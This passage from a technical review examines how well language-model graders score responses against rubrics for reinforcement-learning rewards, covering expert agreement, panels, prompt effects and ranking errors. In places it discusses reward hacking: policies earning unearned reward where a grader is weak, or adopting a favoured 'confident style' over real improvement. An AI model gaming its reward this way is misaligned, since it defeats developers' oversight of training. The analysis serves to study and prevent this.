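| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.89 |

These figures are far higher than HealthBench's. If a grader and an expert mark criteria as met equally often, kappa is exactly twice macro-F1 minus one, so HealthBench's macro-F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since it is easier to settle whether a code change deletes an old function than whether a response gives enough context. The expert review also removed many criteria that people would have disagreed about.

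The sample of 200 verdicts is small, though, and Raghavendra and colleagues give no margins of error. SWE Atlas rubrics average about 14 criteria, so if people graded whole rubrics, the sample would cover only about 14 responses. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 differ by roughly four verdicts, too few to show that either is the better grader. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Its verdicts therefore varied little between runs, but it could still have made the same mistakes each time.

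High agreement per criterion doesn't guarantee reliable results for whole responses. On the codebase questions, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. If a rubric has ten criteria and the grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one that is met, an answer that meets all ten will fail about 26% of the time.

In the much larger RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues score graders by balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates. They chose it because the labels are imbalanced. In the coding half, 698 of 843 criteria are met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The best of 18 graders reached 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding logs. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

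The best graders therefore seem about as accurate as the annotators, but the comparison favors the annotators. Whenever the two groups of annotators agreed, their label was treated as correct, so a grader that spotted a shared mistake lost points. The annotators also weren't specialists in the subjects of the reports. Peng and colleagues required at least an undergraduate education and, for the coding logs, technical knowledge. Their results are good evidence about whether graders can find stated content in a long text, but weaker evidence about scientific or other specialist judgment.

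*PRBench* (2025) offers more than 1,100 expert-written tasks in law and finance, with over 19,000 criteria, which is ample material for checking a grader. But even though experts chose the criteria, a developer who wants to use such rubrics as rewards still needs lawyers or financial professionals to judge whether actual responses meet the criteria.

### What an average hides

A grader can have a good overall score and still be weak on one kind of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on RuVerBench's coding logs, but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use. On research reports, GPT-5.4 scores 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In training, the policy can gain the most unearned reward where the grader is weakest, so the lowest category score deserves more attention than the mean. With prompt-specific rubrics, each criterion applies to too few responses to measure agreement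 on it alone, so developers have to group criteria by type, such as doses, warnings or requests for missing information.

The average also gives every criterion equal weight, even though the criteria count differently toward the reward. In the bicarbonate example, wrongly crediting the dosing criterion adds 5/15, or 0.33, to the reward, while a mistake on the overcorrection criterion changes it by only 0.07. Weighting each error by its criterion's weight would make the statistic better reflect how errors affect training, provided the weights are sensible.

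Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found reason to doubt this. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the criteria that a panel of expert personas simulated by GPT-5.5 considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Because the panel was simulated, this shows a conflict between a model's priorities and the experts' weights, and the experts may be right.

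Rare safety criteria are harder to validate because an ordinary sample contains few failures. In the Google audit, GPT-4.1 graded the summaries as referring people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency conversations, which leaves about 21 failures. If physicians confirmed all 21 and found no others, the grader's true false-positive rate could still be as high as 13% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), even if the cases were independent. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need about 300 failures, all graded correctly. Ordinary sampling would take nearly 6,000 emergency conversations to produce that many, so the developer has to seek out or write responses that fail.

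Compound criteria make agreement hard to interpret because one verdict covers several facts. The dosing criterion requires both an amount and a period. If the expert and the grader disagree on it, the label doesn't show which part they disagree about. If they agree that a response fails, they may have different parts in mind. A response can also meet only part of a compound criterion, and one that gives the amount alone looks nearly right.

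Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria and those that combined several independent conditions, so their scores apply to graders working with unusually clean rubrics. Splitting compound criteria is the obvious remedy, but rubrics that keep them can score higher on common measures of rubric quality. When Aich and colleagues merged criteria in good rubrics, the average relevance of the criteria went up.

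The responses in a validation set usually come from older models than the ones the grader later scores. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their graders on responses from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then used Opus 4.5 to score GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. Agnoli and colleagues note that the models in the original HealthBench results were about two years older than the one behind Google's summaries. Newer models may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving the grader with a larger share of near misses.

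Peng and colleagues examined part of this problem by ranking their 18 graders separately for each of the four models that had produced the coding logs. The rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. This gives developers some evidence that a grader that ranks well on one model's logs will also rank well on another's. But the correlations could be just as high if all 18 graders were less accurate on one model's work.

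## How much depends on the choice of grader model

Changing the grader model can double or triple the number of wrong verdicts, even when the rubric and grading prompt stay the same. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this before choosing graders for their training runs. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they were about to train, respond to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, then had ten models grade the responses.

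The reference verdict on each criterion was the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Seven candidate graders were compared with the full panel, while each panel member was compared with only the other two. In the table, "unearned" means that the grader credited a criterion the panel rejected, and "withheld" means that the grader rejected a criterion the panel credited.

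| Grader | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | Unearned: medical | Unearned: science | Withheld: medical | Withheld: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 97.2% | 96.9% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 95.5% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 95.3% | 96.2% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
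| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the error columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each column gives a share of all verdicts. A grader's agreement, unearned and withheld figures for one subject therefore add up to about 100%. The rates defined in the previous section would be higher.

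Qwen3-30B-A3B is hardly usable as a grader. It agreed with the panel 62% of the time on medicine. A grader that marked every criterion as not met would probably agree about 70% of the time, because the untrained policy met only about 30% of its criteria in a related sample.

The more realistic choice is between GPT-4o-mini, which is popular because it is cheap, and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. GPT-4o-mini contradicts the panel about twice as often as GPT-OSS-120B on medicine and three times as often on science. Mahmoud and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong grader for their training runs.

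GPT-5 did about equally well in both subjects, but GPT-4o-mini scored seven points lower in science than in medicine, and GPT-5-nano scored nearly five points lower. So, at least for small models, doing well in one subject is poor evidence that a grader will do well in another. The comparison provides little evidence about differences between developers, because six of the seven candidates come from OpenAI.

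### The same graders against human experts

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the two training graders and the panel with human experts, using 100 medical and 100 science prompts and about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. The figures are macro-F1:

| Grader | Medical experts | Science experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.763 | 0.745 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
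| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.806 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Panel, "not met" only if unanimous | 0.805 | 0.803 |

GPT-4o-mini is still the weakest, but it trails GPT-OSS-120B by only about 4 points in medicine and 6 in science. The change of statistic doesn't explain the smaller gaps. The earlier table implies macro-F1 gaps of about 10 and 17 points if the panel marked 30% of criteria as met, and similar gaps if it marked half of them as met.

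Errors in the expert labels would make any two graders look more alike. Suppose a grader is right with probability *a*, and an expert's label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the grader. They match when both are right or both are wrong:

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

The measured gap between two graders is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If expert error were the only reason that the best graders score no higher than about 80%, *e* would be about 0.2, and true gaps of 10 and 17 points would shrink to about 6 and 10. This calculation is rough because it treats macro-F1 as accuracy, but the measured gaps are even smaller than these estimates.

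Part of the remainder may come from differences in the material, since the expert labels cover other rubrics and responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the small Qwen model. GPT-OSS-120B may also interpret criteria in ways that the panel shares and experts don't, which would raise its score against the panel but not against experts. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

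GPT-OSS-120B also matches the experts about as well as the panel members do, and slightly better than GPT-5.4 in both subjects. The check therefore supports treating the panel as a better judge than GPT-4o-mini, but not than GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B and the panel disagree on about 8% of criteria, and we don't know which of them an expert would agree with in those cases.

### Strict and lenient graders

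Two graders can be similarly accurate overall and still differ in how readily they give credit. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric grading, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the same research reports from three AI systems. The reports answered 65 questions with 931 criteria in total. The graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, a kappa of 0.53, and Gemini 3 Flash was the more lenient throughout:

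| System that wrote the reports | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both graders rank the systems in the same order, but the extra credit Gemini 3 Flash gives ranges from 4 to 15 points, so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a constant. The graders disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth.

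Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ClinConsensus, where GPT-5.1 was much stricter than physicians. Their other grader, the Qwen3-8B model trained on physicians' verdicts, was lenient only compared with GPT-5.1. It marked more criteria as met for all 11 models, by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The gap varied between models, so the two graders ranked them differently. The rankings had a correlation of 0.79 and shared only two of their top three models.

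Larger or newer models don't always agree more closely with experts. Even before that training, Qwen3-8B had an average macro-F1 of 0.777 against the two physician groups, compared with 0.759 for GPT-5.1. Rao and Callison-Burch report a wider gap on human-graded student chemistry answers. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 78.0% of verdicts, or 80.7% with five graded examples in its prompt, while an earlier team had reached 86.8% by training RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model. But RoBERTa had been trained on answers to the same four questions, graded on the same 27 criteria. A developer whose rubrics are specific to each prompt has no such graded answers for the next prompt.

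### Prompts, batching and settings

Some of GPT-5.1's strictness may come from its prompt, which includes the instruction to "evaluate strictly: the response must clearly demonstrate the required behavior". The prompt also requires any drug or dose named in the rubric to be consistent with current medical knowledge. Under that rule, a grader that judged the 150 mEq dose in the bicarbonate example questionable could fail a response for recommending the dose the criterion requires.

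Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, measured the effect of prompt wording on a sample of HealthBench cases. They compared the majority vote of five models with the physicians' majority, leaving out cases where the physicians were tied. Macro-F1 was 0.681 with HealthBench's criteria in a plain prompt and 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading template. This difference of about 6 points (95% interval 3.5 to 8.8) is larger than the gap between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B on medical cases, though Han and Kim hadn't planned this comparison. Having a model reword every criterion once changed macro-F1 by less than a point.

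Negatively phrased criteria also led to errors here. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response that consisted entirely of requests for more information. It correctly explained that the response failed, but gave the verdict "met". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Such an error isn't a disagreement about medicine, and a developer can find it easily by reading a few explanations beside the verdicts.

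The effect of batching, where a grader judges all the criteria for a response in one call, depends on the material. Mahmoud and colleagues used batching, and when they repeated the medical check with one criterion per call, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Peng and colleagues saw losses of ten points or more from batching on coding logs, perhaps because a grader has to search a long log for the evidence on each criterion.

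Technical settings can also change the verdicts. Han and Kim had to turn on some reasoning for GPT-6 Luna after it failed to rank obviously good answers above obviously bad ones. They also found that one provider's batch service ignored the required output format in all 20 test requests. Zheng and colleagues count any unreadable output as "not met". This rule is a sensible precaution for a benchmark, but combined with a fault like that one, it would make a grader look very strict. Validation therefore applies to a model together with its prompt, settings and parsing code, and changing any of these calls for at least a partial recheck.

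### When graders agree with each other but not with people

Expert labels are expensive, so it is tempting to run several graders and trust the verdicts on which they agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether such agreement implies agreement with people. Their most informative data are 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters:

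| Quality rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (checkable constraints) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On language and invented content, the models agree with each other as much as people do, but they agree with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agree with one another. On task quality, meaning whether the answer did what the question asked, that figure is 88%. High agreement among models would therefore have been a fair guide to their agreement with people on task quality, but misleading on the other two qualities.

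Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as a difference between subjective and objective rubrics. "Hallucinations" fits poorly in the subjective group, because whether an answer contains invented facts is usually a factual question. It may matter more whether a rater can judge a criterion without outside knowledge. In medicine, a rater could check "recommends about 150 mEq" from the text alone, but not "contains no inaccurate claims". The evidence is thin, though, because only one of the three rubrics has a checkable answer, and the raters gave scores on short scales instead of judging detailed criteria.

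The models did worse on a separate set of community health questions. When 14 models chose the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The human labels came from a merged pool, so we don't know how well people would have agreed with each other.

Agreement among models can also rise without any gain in agreement with people. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses in advance, then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of their five graders, clarify the wording of the parts of a rubric on which the graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected statistic like kappa, for any number of raters), rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Their correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. As a control, the same model reworded an equal number of other parts,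 which left agreement among the graders almost unchanged.

Han and Kim explain that an editor given only the graders' disagreement can choose one meaning for an ambiguous phrase, but has no information about which meaning the experts intended. On HealthBench, the same procedure had no detectable effect on agreement among the graders. Macro-F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. This is a weak test, because Han and Kim edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 covered 15% of the cases.

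Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that grader models often agree because they reward the same superficial features. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks at 11 temperature settings, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. The graders' rankings of the 32 models by average score correlated at 0.99, but the correlation on individual responses was 0.72. A reward has to score individual responses, so a developer who sees only the 0.99 would overestimate how well the graders agree on them.

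One of the responses was a pitch to investors for a private tutoring company in China, a business the government had banned in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 9.3, with praise for its professional presentation. Song and colleagues then had each grader write down relevant knowledge and its own rubric before scoring. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

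With this procedure, the average correlation between graders fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on responses by DeepSeek-R1. Song and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the original agreement was superficial. A simpler explanation is that graders with different rubrics naturally agree less. In their own experiments, giving the graders only a shared list of dimensions restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues reply that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are well defined, and that separate rubrics alone wouldn't predict this rise. The pitch shows that shared mistakes of this kind exist, but the fall in correlation is weak evidence of how common they are.

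### Do graders favor their own family?

Models from one developer may share training data and style, so a grader might score answers from its own family too highly. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on the community health questions, where two of the answering models, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, were also graders. They compared each grader's scores for its own family with the human scores and with the other graders' scores. Neither grader favored its own family by more than 0.035 standard deviations, and neither preference was statistically significant. The test covers only these two families, not Claude, GPT or Gemini.

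Several other results could reflect family preference but have other possible explanations. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which gave by far the most unearned credit of the graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, was grading a Qwen model. It graded no other family there, so it may be lenient with everyone. In ClinConsensus, Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three when Zheng and colleagues switched from GPT-5.1 to the grader based on Qwen3-8B. But that grader also agreed better with physicians, so the higher rank may be deserved. Rao and Callison-Burch's figures point slightly away from family preference, because Gemini 3 Flash added less to the score of Gemini DeepResearch than to that of OpenAI's system.

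Under GRPO, a fixed bonus for one model family would cancel out, because every response in a group comes from the same policy. A preference for text that resembles the grader's own writing would still affect training, since some responses in the group will resemble it more than others. These studies compare average scores between families, which doesn't measure that preference.

### Panels from different families

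The argument for a panel is that its members make different mistakes, which a vote or an average can remove. Mukherjee and colleagues' data partly support this. They report angles between sets of scores, which can be converted to correlations. On task quality, one model's scores correlated at about 0.49 with the average of two people's scores, and the average of five models' scores correlated at about 0.63. A third person's scores correlated at only 0.55, which two models were enough to exceed.

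On the other two qualities, the five-model average reached about 0.38 and 0.41, compared with 0.43 and 0.44 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues project that even an unlimited number of similar models would not match the third person. The difference is small, particularly for hallucinations, so a panel can nearly replace one extra person. But averaging removes much of the noise, so the five models probably share some errors if their average still can't match one person.

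Choosing models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors. On the community health questions, the three most similar pairs of graders each combined models from different developers. Han and Kim did find that three Claude models agreed more than three small models from different developers, with a kappa of 0.410 against 0.378 on HealthBench, but two of the Claude models were also larger, so the difference may be due to size.

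A panel can also do worse than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B by majority vote on 80 chatbot conversations. The panel's average kappa was 0.626, while Gemini 3 Flash alone reached 0.679, because the other two models were much weaker and could outvote it. A language model wrote the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. Measured against both groups of experts, Mahmoud and colleagues' unanimous panel of three strong models also scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 alone. However, they chose the unanimous rule out of caution, to call a credit wrong only when all three models rejected it.

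The three panel models agreed with each other on 95 to 97% of criteria, but each had a macro-F1 of only about 0.8 against experts. The two checks used different responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the models differ from each other on about one criterion in twenty and from the experts on perhaps one in five, all three must share most of their differences from the experts. Some of these differences will be errors by the experts, and adding a fourth model of the same kind would not show which ones.

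Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among graders to find ambiguous criteria, and a small set of human labels to decide what those criteria should mean. This is a good use of a panel, but experts who see only the disputed verdicts will miss the mistakes that all the graders share, so experts also need to label some criteria on which every grader agreed.

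## Ranking responses to the same prompt

GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. So does best-of-*n* selection, which samples *n* responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither method benefits from a grader's ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones. Yet most agreement figures pool results from many prompts, and a pooled figure can be high even if the grader ranks the responses to each prompt badly.

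Suppose a physician rates two responses to an easy question 9 and 8, and two responses to a hard question 3 and 2. The grader rates the first pair 8 and 9, and the second pair 2 and 3. The correlation across the four responses is 0.95, but the grader gives the worse response to each question the higher score, so training on its scores would make the policy worse.

### Separating prompts from responses

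Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits every score into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average. For response *i* to prompt *x*, with *S* for the grader's score and *O* for a reference score:

$$S_{x,i} = \mu^S_x + \varepsilon^S_{x,i} \qquad\qquad O_{x,i} = \mu^O_x + \varepsilon^O_{x,i}$$

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the two sets of deviations. In the example above it is −1.

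A second measure, recovery, shows how much the grader's choices are worth. It compares the average reference score of the responses the grader picks with the averages for random and perfect choices:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{picked} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}}$$

Landesberg gives the example of four responses that deserve 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a grader that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0%. A grader that always picks the second-best response has a recovery of −27%, because random picks sometimes get the 0.90 response.

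The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and four responses from Llama models to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100. The test compared these scores with quality scores that came with the data.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of responses with the same score | 67% |
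| Prompts where GPT-5 picked the best response | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

Most of the 0.47 comes from differences between prompts, which account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. These shares allow a rough split of the overall correlation:

$$r = \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\;\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\;\, r_{\text{within}}$$

With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. If GPT-5 had been unable to rank responses to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

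Pooling can also hide the direction of an effect. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their prompts and checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), responses that met more of the rubric seemed to contain as many incorrect claims as others, or fewer, because hard prompts led to both low rubric scores and many errors. After they subtracted each prompt's average, incorrect claims rose as the policy met more of the rubric.

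Easy comparisons inflate even the better measures. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at ordering the original four. Rescaling the scores without changing their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average across five graders, but left recovery almost unchanged because it can't move a better response above a worse one.

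The choice of grader made a large difference here too. On 500 of the prompts, within-prompt correlation ranged from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and recovery from 18.6% to 69.4%. All five graders had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

### Ties and pairwise comparison

GPT-5 could have given any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score. Best-of-*n* selection chooses between tied responses at random, and GRPO gives them the same advantage.

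Asking the grader which of two responses is better removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 chose the better response 78.5% of the time when its separate scores tied but the reference ranked one response higher, so it could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

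The improvement disappeared when the task was to choose among four responses by comparing all six pairs. Recovery was 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, down from 26.2% with separate scores, and 68.6% for GPT-5, down from 79.8%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's figures are so far above its 21.0% in the main test that the two experiments are hard to compare. Pairwise comparison also used at least twice as many tokens. A GRPO group of sixteen responses would need 120 comparisons instead of 16 separate scores.

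The responses in Landesberg's main test came from different models and instructions, while a GRPO group comes from a single policy. The closest match to GRPO was a pilot with four responses per prompt from one model, which gave an overall correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2%. However, the pilot covered only 24 prompts and used another language model as its reference. Landesberg also used holistic scores instead of rubrics, and didn't train any model on them. Whether a rubric ranks responses better than a single score depends partly on how the errors on its criteria combine.

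### How criterion errors add up

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, derive a formula for the difference between two rubric scores. Let *Y* be 1 if a response truly meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The gain Δ of criterion *k* is how much higher the grader scores it, on average, for responses that meet it than for responses that don't. With *K* equally weighted criteria, the reward difference between responses *i* and *j* is

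$$R_i - R_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\Delta_k\,(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk}) + \varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk}\Big]$$

where ε is the remaining error on a particular response. A constant bonus or penalty on a criterion cancels out. For yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is 1 minus the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate, so a criterion that the grader judges badly has less influence than its weight suggests. A dosing criterion with weight 5 and a gain of 0.3 would count for less than an explanation criterion with weight 4 and a gain of 0.8.

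In Fan and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B, a small open model, the gain for yes-or-no verdicts averaged 0.71 but varied widely between criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The grader's unrounded scores ranked a pair of responses correctly 99% of the time when the better response met the criteria with higher gains, but 86% of the time when the worse response did.

Now take a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria and a grader that gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. Two responses truly differ by one criterion. The gain is 0.8, so the better response leads by 0.8 points on average. Each of the 20 verdicts has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of √1.8, or 1.34. Under a normal approximation, with ties split evenly, the probability of the wrong order is

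$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.8}{1.34}\right) \approx 0.28$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact count gives nearly the same answer. The better response scores higher 60% of the time, the two tie 24% of the time, and the worse response scores higher 16% of the time. A grader that is right on 90% of criteria therefore gets the order of these two responses right only about 72% of the time.

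How often the grader misorders two responses depends heavily on how different they are. If they differ by three criteria instead of one, it gets the order wrong about 4% of the time. If they differ by one criterion in a rubric of twenty, it's wrong 34% of the time, because the other criteria add errors but no real difference. The grader's within-prompt correlation also depends on how much the responses differ. If the true number of criteria met has a standard deviation of 2 among responses to a prompt, the correlation is 0.86. If training makes the responses more alike and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.39, even though the grader is still right on 90% of criteria.

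### Errors that cancel and errors that favor a style

A grader's errors may not be independent. In each row of the next table, the grader gets about 10% of its verdicts wrong, and the two responses again differ by one criterion out of ten.

| Pattern of errors | Wrong order (ties split) |
|---|---|
| Independent on every verdict | 28% |
| One criterion per prompt gets the same verdict for both responses, whatever they say | 5% |
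| Responses in a confident style get credit for two criteria they fail; half of all responses have this style | 25% |

In the second row, misreading the criterion usually affects both responses equally, so the error cancels out. It matters only in the one case in ten where that is the one criterion on which the responses differ, and then it produces a tie.

The first and third graders look almost equally bad, but they would affect training quite differently. The first grader's random reversals mostly cancel out over many prompts. The third grader reverses the order only when the worse response is in the confident style and the better one isn't. The policy gains two criteria by adopting that style but only one by making the real improvement. Neither the agreement rate nor the share of wrongly ordered pairs reveals this, so a developer has to check what the wrongly preferred responses have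 in common.

### Ties in rubric totals

Adding up yes-or-no verdicts often produces ties. This conflicts with the first requirement in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), that rewards in a GRPO group should vary whenever the responses differ in quality.

One remedy is to use the grader's confidence in each verdict, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". On a dataset with labeled criteria, Fan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly with these continuous scores and 74.1% with yes-or-no verdicts, counting ties as failures. For the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 96.9% and 91.0%.

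Pairwise accuracy can make the ranking of a whole group look better than it is. In a second dataset, with six responses to each prompt and 16 criteria, Qwen3.6-27B ranked 93.4% of pairs correctly with continuous scores but put all six responses in the right order for only 37.0% of prompts. Both datasets defined the correct order by the number of criteria each response met, so these figures don't show whether an expert would rank the responses the same way.

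*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a response's quality from which criteria it met and how difficult each one is. The method separated 83.3% of pairs of medical responses that met the same number of criteria. Training with it raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, though each condition had one training run. No expert judged whether the method ranked the formerly tied responses correctly.

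### When experts' own totals rank poorly

Even experts can rank responses poorly when they use a rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate responses to 30 legal tasks. Practicing lawyers scored some of the responses with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. The average rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the intended order, while rankings from the comparisons reached 0.908. In individual judgments, the lawyers favored the response with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time in direct comparisons and 54.2% with rubrics.

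About three-quarters of comparisons on single criteria were ties, so most criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. A grader that matched the lawyers on every criterion would have ranked the responses just as poorly. Eight language models that Yang and colleagues tested as graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics.

However, the responses intended to be better were also longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length is associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them. If length explained that whole share, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the figure for rubrics. Longer legal work may be better, since it can cover more exceptions and details. The study therefore gives good evidence that these rubrics failed to separate the intended quality levels, but weaker evidence that the lawyers' comparisons measured legal quality.

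### The preference test in Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether graders of different sizes prefer the better of two medical responses. They took physician-approved answers from HealthBench and had OpenAI's o3 model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Manual screening left 3,027 pairs. The graders rated each response from 1 to 10, with or without a rubric, and succeeded if they rated the original answer higher.

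Rubrics improved accuracy for every grader and helped the smaller ones most, which narrowed the gap between them and the larger graders. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. This is evidence that a specific list of criteria can partly make up for a weak grader.

But the test may be easier than ranking a policy's responses. The reference answer behind a rubric was probably the same physician-approved answer that the grader had to prefer, in which case the rubric partly described that answer. The worse response also had a planted flaw, while two responses from one policy may have different strengths. And because the graders gave a single rating, the test doesn't show how well summing separate verdicts would rank the pairs.

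Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with different graders. With rubrics, the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen grader scored 26.7%, while those trained with 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter graders scored 25.0% and 26.2%. The larger graders ranked pairs better but didn't produce better policies here, although the differences are small and reported without margins of error.

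### Errors among the best responses

Ranking errors matter more in some places than in others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. They analyze a policy that maximizes the grader's score *u*, minus a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the starting policy. In the best solution, each response becomes more or less likely in proportion to exp(*u*/*β*). They assume that both true quality and the grader's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the starting policy's responses. If *q*(*u*) is the true quality of a response that gets score *u*, the average quality after training is

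$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With *β* = 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from what was the top tenth by grader score, and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth. Reversing the order of the bottom tenth therefore has almost no effect on the average quality of 0.90, and reversing the top tenth lowers it only to 0.89. But as the penalty weakens, quality under a perfect grader approaches 1, while under the grader with the reversed top tenth it peaks at about 0.93 and then falls towards 0.90.

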